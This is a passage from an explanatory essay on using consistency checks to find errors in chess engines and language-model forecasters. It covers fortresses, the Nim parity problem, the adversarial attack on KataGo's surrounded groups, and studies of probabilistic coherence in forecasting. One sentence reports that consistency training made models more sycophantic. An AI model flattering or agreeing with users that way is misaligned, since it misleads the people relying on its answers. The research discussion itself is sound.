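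3. **Repeat both searches at several greater depths, odd and even.** Agreement at one depth isn't enough, as the Carlsen position shows. If the gap closes and stays closed, record where the verdicts settle, because that suggests which of the earlier ones was wrong. It doesn't prove it, since a deeper search can repeat an error.
4. **Compare the recommended moves.** Translate the move from the transformed board back to the original. If the engine recommends the same move on both, the gap may not affect play. If it recommends different ones, search the position after each move to see whether one is actually worse.
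5. **Keep the violations that remain.** A large gap that survives deeper search in a position that isn't clearly won deserves a check with a tablebase or a different engine.

The fourth step can matter even in familiar openings. In the Lichess forum post *why is the engine move in the italian game vs two knights*, a player describes a position where the engine recommends a knight attack for White. With the colours swapped, the engine recommends a pawn move instead, and Lichess labelled the player's knight attack an inaccuracy. The two moves may be almost equally good, in which case either recommendation is reasonable but the label is misleading. A deeper search of both moves would help the player decide whether to change openings or ignore the label.

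## Verdicts that are consistent and wrong

Sorting violations only helps with errors that cause a violation. Some of the best-documented mistakes by strong engines cause none, because the engine makes the same mistake on the mirrored board, after its own recommended move, and sometimes after a much longer search.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one player has far more material but can't make progress. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a famous example. White has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. It is White's move.

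White draws by moving only the king and keeping it on light squares. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves. The three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, and White's king and pawns all stand on light ones, so Black can never capture anything or give check. White only has to avoid taking a rook, because that would let Black's other pieces out.

A person can work this out in a minute or two. An engine mostly evaluates the positions at the end of its search, and Black is far ahead in material in all of them. To find the draw by search alone, it would have to look ahead to the fifty-move limit or show that Black can't avoid repeating the position, and three bishops can move around in an enormous number of ways.

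*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, judged variations of this position. It recognised the draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. It was also right when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but wrong when a fourth extra pawn was added. Its verdict seems to depend on how much material Black has, although none of the extra material helps.

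The usual rules would probably miss this error. A colour swap or a left-right reflection preserves both the fortress and the material. A bishop move leaves Black as far ahead in material as before, so the recommended-move rule holds too. Another rule is that extra material for Black should not worsen Black's prospects, and an engine whose evaluation favours Black more with each added bishop satisfies it. A stricter rule would expose the error by requiring equal verdicts with one and two dark-squared bishops, since the second bishop changes nothing here. But a tester has to recognise the fortress before applying that rule, and so already knows that the position is a draw.

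Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a tournament game in which Leela built one from a lost position against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and evaluated its position as 7 pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, so Stockfish was wrong by almost a full point on the expected-score scale while its verdict hardly changed from move to move.

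One of Leela's transformer networks evaluated the same position much more accurately. It gave the defender a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of losing, and it put 92.8% of its move probability on the only move that draws. However, the network's developers picked this game to illustrate its strengths, so the game is little evidence of how often the network recognises a fortress.

### How engines score on fortress tests

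Zahavy and colleagues assembled 53 positions for a broader test. Most were fortresses or variations of two Penrose positions, but the set also included some wins and losses. They counted a position as solved if a program's verdict after searching was close enough to the true result.

| Program | Solved with 2 minutes per position | Solved with 20 minutes per position |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
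| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses. The code helps a lot in a short search, but in a 20-minute search it leads to only one more correct verdict. Stockfish 15 judged about eight more positions correctly when it searched ten times as long, but it was still wrong on 23. Many of the 53 positions are closely related, so the percentages partly reflect which fortresses the researchers chose to vary.

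These results are from 2023. Stockfish has since reached version 19, and Leela has improved as well. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela with transformer networks won a knockout cup and two other events in the Top Chess Engine Championship against fields that included Stockfish. But an engine can win tournaments without judging fortresses well, so these wins can't replace a new test.

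An earlier study had similar results. Zahavy and colleagues recount that in 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses, added or removed pieces, and tested several Leela networks on them. Even the best network failed on some of them after a million search steps. Often the search had barely explored the right move, and in other cases it found the move but still misjudged the position.

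Training on fortresses helps, but the improvement doesn't carry over well to positions unlike those used in training. Zahavy and colleagues took a smaller version of AlphaZero that solved about 4% of the set and started half of its training games from test positions, including some from a second puzzle set, without giving it the answers. It then solved 96%. When they trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, it solved 15. But when the 17 were the Penrose position described above and its variations, so that training included nothing closely related, it solved only 2.

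Some mistakes about fortresses are inconsistent. Before the smaller AlphaZero was trained on the puzzles, its network predicted a win for White in the Penrose position, while its search predicted a loss. Comparing the two predictions would have revealed an error, although neither was right.

### A checkmate that Leela hardly examined

In a fortress, the engine examines the right moves but misjudges the positions they lead to. An engine can also be wrong because it hardly examines the right move. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested both engines on a puzzle that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The puzzle became famous in 1987, when the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal solved it.

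In the corrected version, White has a king on d6, a knight on g4, a bishop on d1 and pawns on d7 and g3. Black has a king on h7, knights on a6 and h8, a bishop on b4 and pawns on c3, c5, e3 and h6. White can force checkmate in 15 moves, starting with a knight check on f6. Two moves later White has to give up that knight, and for many moves White has little visible compensation.

Leela searched 60 million nodes and scored White's best move at −4.67 pawns, an expected score of about −0.88. The correct value is 1, so the error is close to the largest possible. Of the positions it searched, 7.4% followed the winning knight check and 92.5% followed another knight move, which captures the pawn on e3. The network had initially favoured the capture over the check by 15.8% to 7.4%. The search didn't correct this because White appears to be losing until the search finds the whole mating sequence.

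The recommended-move rule doesn't expose the error. If White captures on e3, Black does seem to be better, so the verdicts before and after the move agree. A colour swap gives Leela's network almost the same input, so it should lead to almost the same search. A left-right reflection is slightly more likely to expose the error, because it might change the network's output enough that the search explores different moves.

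A stricter rule would reveal the error. Under it, a position must be worth at least as much to the player to move as the position after any of that player's legal moves, including those the engine rejected. When Maharaj and colleagues played the knight check for Leela, it found the checkmate after 5.5 million nodes. The original search had already used about 4.4 million nodes on that move. Searching each of White's 20 legal moves for 5.5 million nodes would take 110 million nodes, less than twice as many as the failed search used.

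Stockfish found the checkmate only after 24 minutes and about 1.9 billion nodes. The mate is 30 half-moves deep, but Stockfish had reached a nominal depth of 37 before finding it, because it searches unpromising moves less deeply. In the original version of the puzzle, which White also wins, Stockfish at depth 30 scored the position at −2.84 and didn't rank the winning move among its top five. A tester who stopped at that depth would have found two very different engines agreeing on the wrong winner.

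The puzzle is artificial, but the problem also occurs in games. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish. White had a forced checkmate in five moves, and Leela failed to find it after searching more than a million nodes. They note that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

### Nim, where the right answer is always known

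Zhou and Riis mainly studied Nim, a game with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are no draws, so every position has a value of 1 or −1.

A simple calculation gives the winner. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise at least one move makes every count even, and that move wins. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

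| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the counts are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9. That leaves 2, or 0010 in binary, and changes the counts to 0, 2, 2 and 4.

Zhou and Riis trained a program like AlphaZero on Nim and gave it this position. Its network put 97.4% of its move probability on taking 8 counters, which loses. The program had tried the winning move about once after 65,536 search steps and about nine times after 4.2 million. It gave each of its top four moves less than a 13% chance of winning, so it treated a won position as lost. As in the chess puzzle, the recommended-move rule detects no error, because taking 8 counters really does lose.

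The network's verdicts became less accurate as heaps were added. It picked the right winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about half with seven, which is no better than guessing. In the starting position with seven heaps, it scored the moves it favoured near 0, and 4.2 million search steps didn't find any of the three winning moves. A verdict of 0 is always wrong by 1 in Nim. But a program that gives 0 everywhere passes a check that swaps two heaps, and passes the recommended-move check until the game ends.

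Nim is hard for a network because the winner depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Adding a single counter can change who wins, and if one heap is hidden, it may be impossible to tell anything about who is winning from the others. In chess, seeing half the board is usually enough to get some idea of who is ahead, so a network can learn from partial patterns.

Two further experiments tested this explanation. In a version of Nim where each player may only take from certain heaps, parity doesn't matter, and the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. In the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables. This roughly doubled the accuracy of the program's move preferences but hardly changed that of its verdicts, so the evidence that parity is the obstacle is stronger for moves than for verdicts. Zhou and Riis used small networks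 and short training searches, and they don't claim to have proved that such programs can't master Nim.

They also constructed a chess position in which spare pawn moves act as Nim counters. Leela's network gave 50.4% of its move probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But it correctly gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the winning move, and the search selected that move within a few nodes. Comparing the network's most probable move with its value estimates would have exposed this mistake immediately.

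### A surrounded group in Go

Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, and it wins by exploiting an error of this kind. Zhou and Riis cite this work as evidence of how fragile such programs can be. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays close to 100% until shortly before it loses the whole ring.

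Rotating or reflecting the board leaves the ring intact, so a symmetry check would probably miss the danger. The recommended-move rule would show a huge gap, but only once the ring was nearly lost. KataGo's developers later added such positions to its training, which helped against the known attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat the improved versions in 2024. Searching deeper made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

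### What can expose a shared error

In all these cases, the verdicts that a check compares share most or all of the error, so the difference between them shows little or none of it. The engine lacks an idea, such as a fortress, or neglects a move. Mirroring the board changes neither, and a longer search may spend more time on the same wrong moves. To find the error, the tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same evaluation and search.

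An engine of a different design can reveal that a consistent verdict is wrong. Leela's network recognised a fortress that Stockfish missed. Stockfish found a checkmate that Leela missed, even though Maharaj and colleagues had, by their own estimate, given Leela 34 times as much computing power by tournament standards. The second engine still needs enough time, as Stockfish's verdict at depth 30 shows.

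Different versions of the same engine help less. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten AlphaZero players together and rewarded nine of them for playing differently from the others. For 55% of the positions in the Penrose set, at least one of the ten found the solution, while ordinary AlphaZero solved 45%. But when the researchers had to choose a player for each position without knowing the answer, the team solved 50%, no more than its main player did alone.

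A tablebase settles the question if the position has few enough pieces. Zahavy and colleagues' set includes a 1953 fortress in which two knights and a pawn hold out against a queen and a pawn. With the kings, that is seven pieces, so the free tables cover it. The Penrose position has 17 pieces and Plaskett's puzzle has 13, both far too many for a tablebase.

Playing the position out can also reveal a wrong verdict, provided both sides play well enough. In the game between Leela and Stockfish, the draw showed that Stockfish's verdict was wrong. But if Leela played both sides of Plaskett's puzzle, it would probably capture on e3 and lose, which would seem to confirm its mistaken verdict. The tester should therefore also start games from moves the engine rejected, and have a different engine play at least one side.

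Raising the move counter is a quick way to test a suspected fortress without playing on. If the counter is set to 80 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, the stronger side has to make progress within the next 20, which is a much easier span for an engine to search. A verdict that then falls from a certain win to a draw suggests a fortress but doesn't prove one, because some real wins take longer.

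### How common such errors are

The studies of fortresses, Plaskett's puzzle and Nim don't estimate how often strong engines are consistently wrong in ordinary games. Researchers chose most of the chess positions because engines fail on them, so the failure rates can't be applied to other positions.

The tablebase study by Haque and colleagues comes closer, because it covered every relevant position in a set of small endings. The stronger Leela network made no mistakes in three-piece endings when it used 400 search steps. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, it chose a wrong move 2% of the time without search, 0.03% with 400 steps and about 0.001% with 1,600. Deeper search corrects nearly all mistakes in this ending, but it may not in middlegames.

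These figures also include every wrong move, whether or not a consistency check would have exposed it. Running Leela on the reflected positions as well would show how many of the mistakes it repeats.

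## Using consistency checks where the answers cannot be looked up

A chess tester who doubts an engine's evaluation can run a longer search, consult a tablebase or have the position played out. Someone who asks whether a country will hold free elections in 2035 must decide how far to trust a forecast years before the answer is known. Language models that forecast events are a good test of how much consistency checks help in that situation, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions and score their answers to those that resolve within months.

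### From board symmetries to the rules of probability

Forecasters give probabilities, so the consistency checks use the rules of probability instead of board symmetries. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

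Suppose a forecaster answers five questions separately:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| The party wins the election | 0.60 |
| The party does not win the election | 0.50 |
| The party wins by at least five points | 0.30 |
| The tax bill passes, if the party wins | 0.50 |
| The party wins and the tax bill passes | 0.40 |

The forecast for a five-point win is consistent with the forecast for a win, because it is lower. The first two forecasts add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so their errors add up to at least 0.10 and at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more. The rule for conditional probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for a win and a tax bill together, but the forecaster said 0.40. Only an error in the 0.60 could explain both violations, because it is the only forecast that appears in both rules. Changing it to 0.50 would satisfy the first rule and changing it to 0.80 would satisfy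 the second, but no value satisfies both. At least two of the five forecasts are therefore wrong.

"Wrong" here means wrong given the information available. A model that searches the web separately for each question may find different articles and reach two probabilities that are each reasonable but inconsistent with each other. The inconsistency then shows that the model hasn't used everything it could have found.

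Prediction markets also break these rules. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes contracts on January rainfall in Dallas whose prices implied that more than 3 inches of rain was more likely than more than 2 inches. At least one price had to be wrong, and an AI forecaster took the contradiction as a reason to trust the market less.

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. For example, the sports records the models predicted did not improve steadily from year to year. But the researchers would have had to wait for the outcomes to learn how accurate the forecasts were.

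### Ten checks on questions that later resolved

Two of those researchers, Paleka and Tramèr, then took part in a study that could compare consistency with accuracy, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and August 2024. They also used 1,000 of the 2,621 questions that a language model wrote from news articles, which resolved in July and August. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the model changed names and other details in some questions to produce more events that didn't. An AI search service supplied the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests.

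GPT-4o wrote the related questions, such as the negation of a question or a combination of two. Random combinations can be absurd, such as a question about the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model therefore scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each check. Another model call rejected questions that didn't have the intended logical relation.

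The researchers tested 15 forecasters built from versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. Some of the forecasters reasoned in writing before answering. For each of ten rules, most forecasters answered 200 sets of questions from the websites and 300 from the news.

The study used two measures of inconsistency. The arbitrage measure treats probabilities as prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If the forecaster gives p to an event and r to its negation, that profit is

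V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

For p = 0.50 and r = 0.60, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns 0.01 whatever the outcome. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.10 away from 1, but the profit is 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

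The frequentist measure compares the gap with the noise one would expect from a forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts how often the event happens. For a negation it is

|p + r − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + r(1 − r) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The threshold of 0.129 corresponds to a 99% confidence interval for 400 simulations. The pair 0.50 and 0.60 scores 0.143, so it is a violation on this measure too.

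The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25. The table shows how strongly each measure of inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across the remaining forecasters. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

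| Rule | Websites, arbitrage | Websites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| An event is no likelier than its consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| P plus Q equals "both" plus "either" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
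| "Both" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| "Either" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| "Either" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "both" | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| P equals its average over Q and not Q | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
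| All rules combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional probability check was the best guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The negation check was a decent guide on the website questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that did better on it were, if anything, less accurate. With 15 forecasters, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.51 to be distinguishable from zero, and these 15 are not independent because several share an underlying model.

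One likely reason for the differences is that some rules are easy to satisfy by hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules. The three it fails are the two that multiply conditional probabilities and the one about "Q but not P", because neither 0.5 × 0.5 nor 0.5 + 0.5 equals 0.5. On the news questions, those three rules have correlations between 0.63 and 0.77, and only one of the other seven comes close.

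Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. For comparison, they correlated the models' error rates on a general knowledge test with the Brier score and got 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news ones, so consistency was a somewhat better guide to forecasting accuracy than general ability. But like the language-model chess study, their study compares whole forecasters and doesn't show which of a forecaster's answers to distrust.

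### Newer models and stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns without naming the company. The model then gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, answering one question per session.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest profit such bets can guarantee per dollar staked and prove that it equals the smallest error the worst forecast could have. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, a gap of 0.0334. The errors in the three forecasts must add up to at least that gap, so at least one forecast is off by 0.0111 or more. The same reasoning shows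 that at least one of two mirrored chess verdicts is off by at least half the gap between them.

This minimum error averaged 0.002 for the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

This correlation warrants caution. The accuracy ranking is uncertain, since the Brier scores clearly separate only 32 of the 105 pairs of models. Some of the models may also have seen the returns in training. A model that had memorized them would be both accurate and consistent, which would strengthen the correlation without providing any evidence about real forecasting.

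Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less consistent when they added that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. When it answered all 14 questions at once, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

### Predictable changes of mind

In chess, an evaluation should stay the same after a best move, so a single large change is inconsistent. A single change in a forecast isn't necessarily inconsistent, because there may have been news. But a rational forecaster shouldn't expect the forecast to rise or fall on average. Someone who is at 70% today and expects to be at 80% tomorrow should already say 80%. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a tester can check it over many questions.

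He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model read six language models' reasoning and estimate the probability it expressed at each step. They then fitted the line

change in probability = M × earlier probability + constant

M should be zero. When the models reasoned on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. For forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037, so a starting probability 0.50 higher went with a change about 0.02 higher at each step.

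Set-ups with an M further from zero, in either direction, also had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. He and colleagues did not find this link when the models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. Some of their prompts told the model to stick to its first view, which could worsen both M and the Brier score, but they also ran analyses that controlled for the prompt.

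*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy estimates of a model's beliefs bias this kind of test. If the first estimate is too high by chance, the next change looks too low, which pushes M down. Such noise would therefore hide the effect that He and colleagues found rather than create it. A cautious opening is a more likely alternative explanation. A model that begins with "it's hard to say" and later commits to an answer will have a positive M even if that answer was fixed from the start.

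### Making forecasts agree

If inconsistency is correlated with error, removing it might improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program generates a related question, gets a forecast for it and moves both forecasts to the consistent values that a trader would choose. For two wordings of one question, that value is an average of the two forecasts on the log-odds scale. The program can repeat this on the adjusted forecasts. The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds.

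| Adjusted for | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Average over ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Two wordings | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and two wordings | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Average over Q and not Q | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two single adjustments slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or reduce violations of rules it doesn't target. Using all ten rules also takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

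Averaging a forecast with the one implied by its negation may hurt accuracy because models forecast negations worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search the web and answer 1,587 questions. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although each pair concerns the same event. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was typically off by about 0.22.

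The formula that splits the squared error of two chess verdicts also applies here. The two Brier scores average 0.164. Subtracting a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts, about 0.012, gives a Brier score of 0.152 for their average. Averaging would therefore remove every contradiction between an event and its negation without changing the score on the original questions.

Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set can't increase the total squared error, because the outcomes are always consistent. But the forecasts that improve may be for questions nobody asked. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the right values are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the adjustment makes it wrong.

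Yuan and colleagues compared several methods for reconciling the forecasts. The trained methods use a smaller model that reads the forecasts for related questions, in most cases with the reasoning behind them. "Violations" covers negations and sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
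| GPT-5.1, told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Both methods that achieved perfect consistency did worse than averaging ten runs. The trained model was equally accurate with and without the penalty for inconsistency, but it lost most of its advantage when it couldn't read the reasoning. The reasoning sometimes shows which of two contradictory forecasts to change, which can't be determined from the contradiction alone.

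Training for accuracy alone still halved the violations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a weaker effect in the same direction. It trained a small model to forecast, then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on questions that resolve as late as 2028. Violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and 4% on the frequentist one, although results on the negation check got worse. In these studies, forecasters became more consistent as they became more accurate, but forcing them to be consistent did little to improve their accuracy.

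Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless train language models for consistency. They would combine this with ordinary training on correct answers, because a model trained only for consistency can satisfy the checks with trivial solutions. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

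### Are coherent people more accurate?

Researchers who study human judgement call consistency between probabilities "coherence". Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) distinguish two ways coherence can be related to accuracy, and their findings support both. In some tasks, coherence is part of the right answer. If a puzzle states how common a disease is and how reliable a test for it is, for example, the rules of probability determine the chance that a patient is ill. In other tasks, such as forecasting an election, coherence is only a clue that a person knows the subject. Results from puzzles like the disease example may therefore overstate how much coherence reveals about the accuracy of forecasts.

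A group forecast can also weight each person by how coherent their forecasts are, which has the advantage of requiring no record of past performance. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* derives each person's weight from several related forecasts by that person.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports the largest test, which used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Its algorithm looks for a coherent set of probabilities close to everyone's estimates, and gives more weight to people who seem credible. This was significantly more accurate than the same approach with equal weights. But coherence was only one of the algorithm's two measures of credibility, so the improvement can't be attributed to coherence alone.

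Collins and colleagues also found that coherence weighting sometimes makes group forecasts less accurate, especially when it gives a few people most of the weight. This is because averaging fewer forecasts cancels less of the individual error. If 16 people make independent errors, averaging all their forecasts cuts the typical error to a quarter, while averaging only those of the four most coherent people cuts it to half. Those four would need individual errors less than half the usual size for the smaller group to do better.

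### Where forecasting differs from chess

A program can mirror a chessboard perfectly, but a language model usually writes the related questions used to check forecasts. A small change in a deadline or definition can break the logical relation between them. Yuan and colleagues had a model check the generated questions, then reviewed 150 of the approved sets by hand, 50 for each type of rule. They found no mistakes, but with samples of this size, the error rate for each type could still be up to 5.8%.

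Such mistakes matter more as forecasters improve. Suppose 5% of the pairs are flawed and every flawed pair looks like a violation. If the forecaster contradicts itself on half of the sound pairs, about a tenth of the apparent violations are false. If it contradicts itself on only 2% of the sound pairs, nearly three quarters of the apparent violations are false.

In chess, a longer search often shows which of two conflicting verdicts was wrong. More computation helps a forecaster only while there is more to find out, and it cannot reveal an outcome that depends on future events. Running the GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times with web search made it noticeably more accurate. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each stock question five times, the answer stayed the same for 95% of the questions, so averaging removed little of the inconsistency.

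Forecasts can also share an error that comes from outside the model. If a false report says that a candidate has withdrawn, a forecaster might give that candidate a 1% chance of winning, a 99% chance of not winning and a 0.5% chance of winning by five points. These forecasts are consistent with one another. A second model that reads the same report will probably agree, whereas a second chess engine at least calculates from the actual position.

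Another difference is that a tester can compare consistency with accuracy only on questions that have resolved, and most of those had short deadlines. Generalising from them is risky, because the negation rule's correlation with accuracy changed sign between two sets of questions that resolved in the same summer. Andrews and Sarkar found three to four times as much inconsistency in forecasts of stock returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead as in forecasts for the next day. Nobody can say whether the longer-range forecasts are also less accurate until the first outcomes arrive in 2027.

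Finally, forecasters are easier to adapt to the checks than chess engines are. Leela passes the colour-swap check mainly because its programmers built the symmetry into its input. A forecasting company can get perfect scores on many rules with a few lines of code that adjust the model's probabilities after it answers.

### How much of the chess evidence carries over

The best argument for extrapolating from chess is that the main lessons apply whatever the verdicts are about. A violation proves an error, the size of the gap sets a minimum for that error, and any error the verdicts share cancels out, so the check misses it. Chess also gives the checks every advantage, and engines can still be consistent but wrong about a fortress, so the same can happen to forecasters predicting a war. In both fields, systems that become more accurate also tend to become more consistent.

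The best argument against applying chess results to forecasters is that inconsistencies in the two fields have different causes. Stockfish's come largely from the order of moves and an unfinished search. A language model making forecasts may contradict itself because of a question's wording or an irrelevant remark about coffee. How well an inconsistency predicts error depends on its cause, so even a precise result for Leela wouldn't apply to a forecaster.

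Strong engines also rarely show large gaps, while o1-mini failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' negation checks. When a check flags half of all forecasts, a flagged forecast can be at most twice as likely to be wrong as the average one, even if the check catches every error. That ratio can be much higher when violations are rare.

The warnings from chess therefore apply to forecasting too, but estimating how often a violation signals a serious error requires data from forecasting itself.

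### A procedure for forecasts without answers

1. **Choose rules that hedging can't satisfy.** Include conditional probabilities, since a forecaster that always answers 50% fails those. Read a sample of the generated questions to make sure the logical relations are real.
2. **Ask each question in a separate session, with the same date and access to the same information.** Asking them together may produce consistent answers, which is useful for making decisions but hides the inconsistency a tester wants to measure.
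3. **Treat a violation as proof that at least one forecast is wrong.** Work out the smallest possible error, then compare the reasoning and sources behind the forecasts. Averaging them without looking may spoil the better one.
4. **Estimate what a violation predicts, using resolved questions.** Choose questions close in subject and time span to the ones that matter, and compare the Brier scores of forecasts with and without violations. One outcome reveals little about one probability, so this takes many questions. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 340 questions in each group give a margin of error of ±0.03 on the difference.
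5. **Keep some kinds of rule out of training and adjustment.** New questions of the same kind aren't enough. The forecaster that Paleka and colleagues adjusted for negation did very well on negation while its conditional probabilities got worse, and only a different rule could reveal that.
6. **Never read a pass as proof of accuracy.** It means that the check found no contradiction. Before relying on the forecast, compare it with how often similar events have happened, and with a forecaster that uses different sources.
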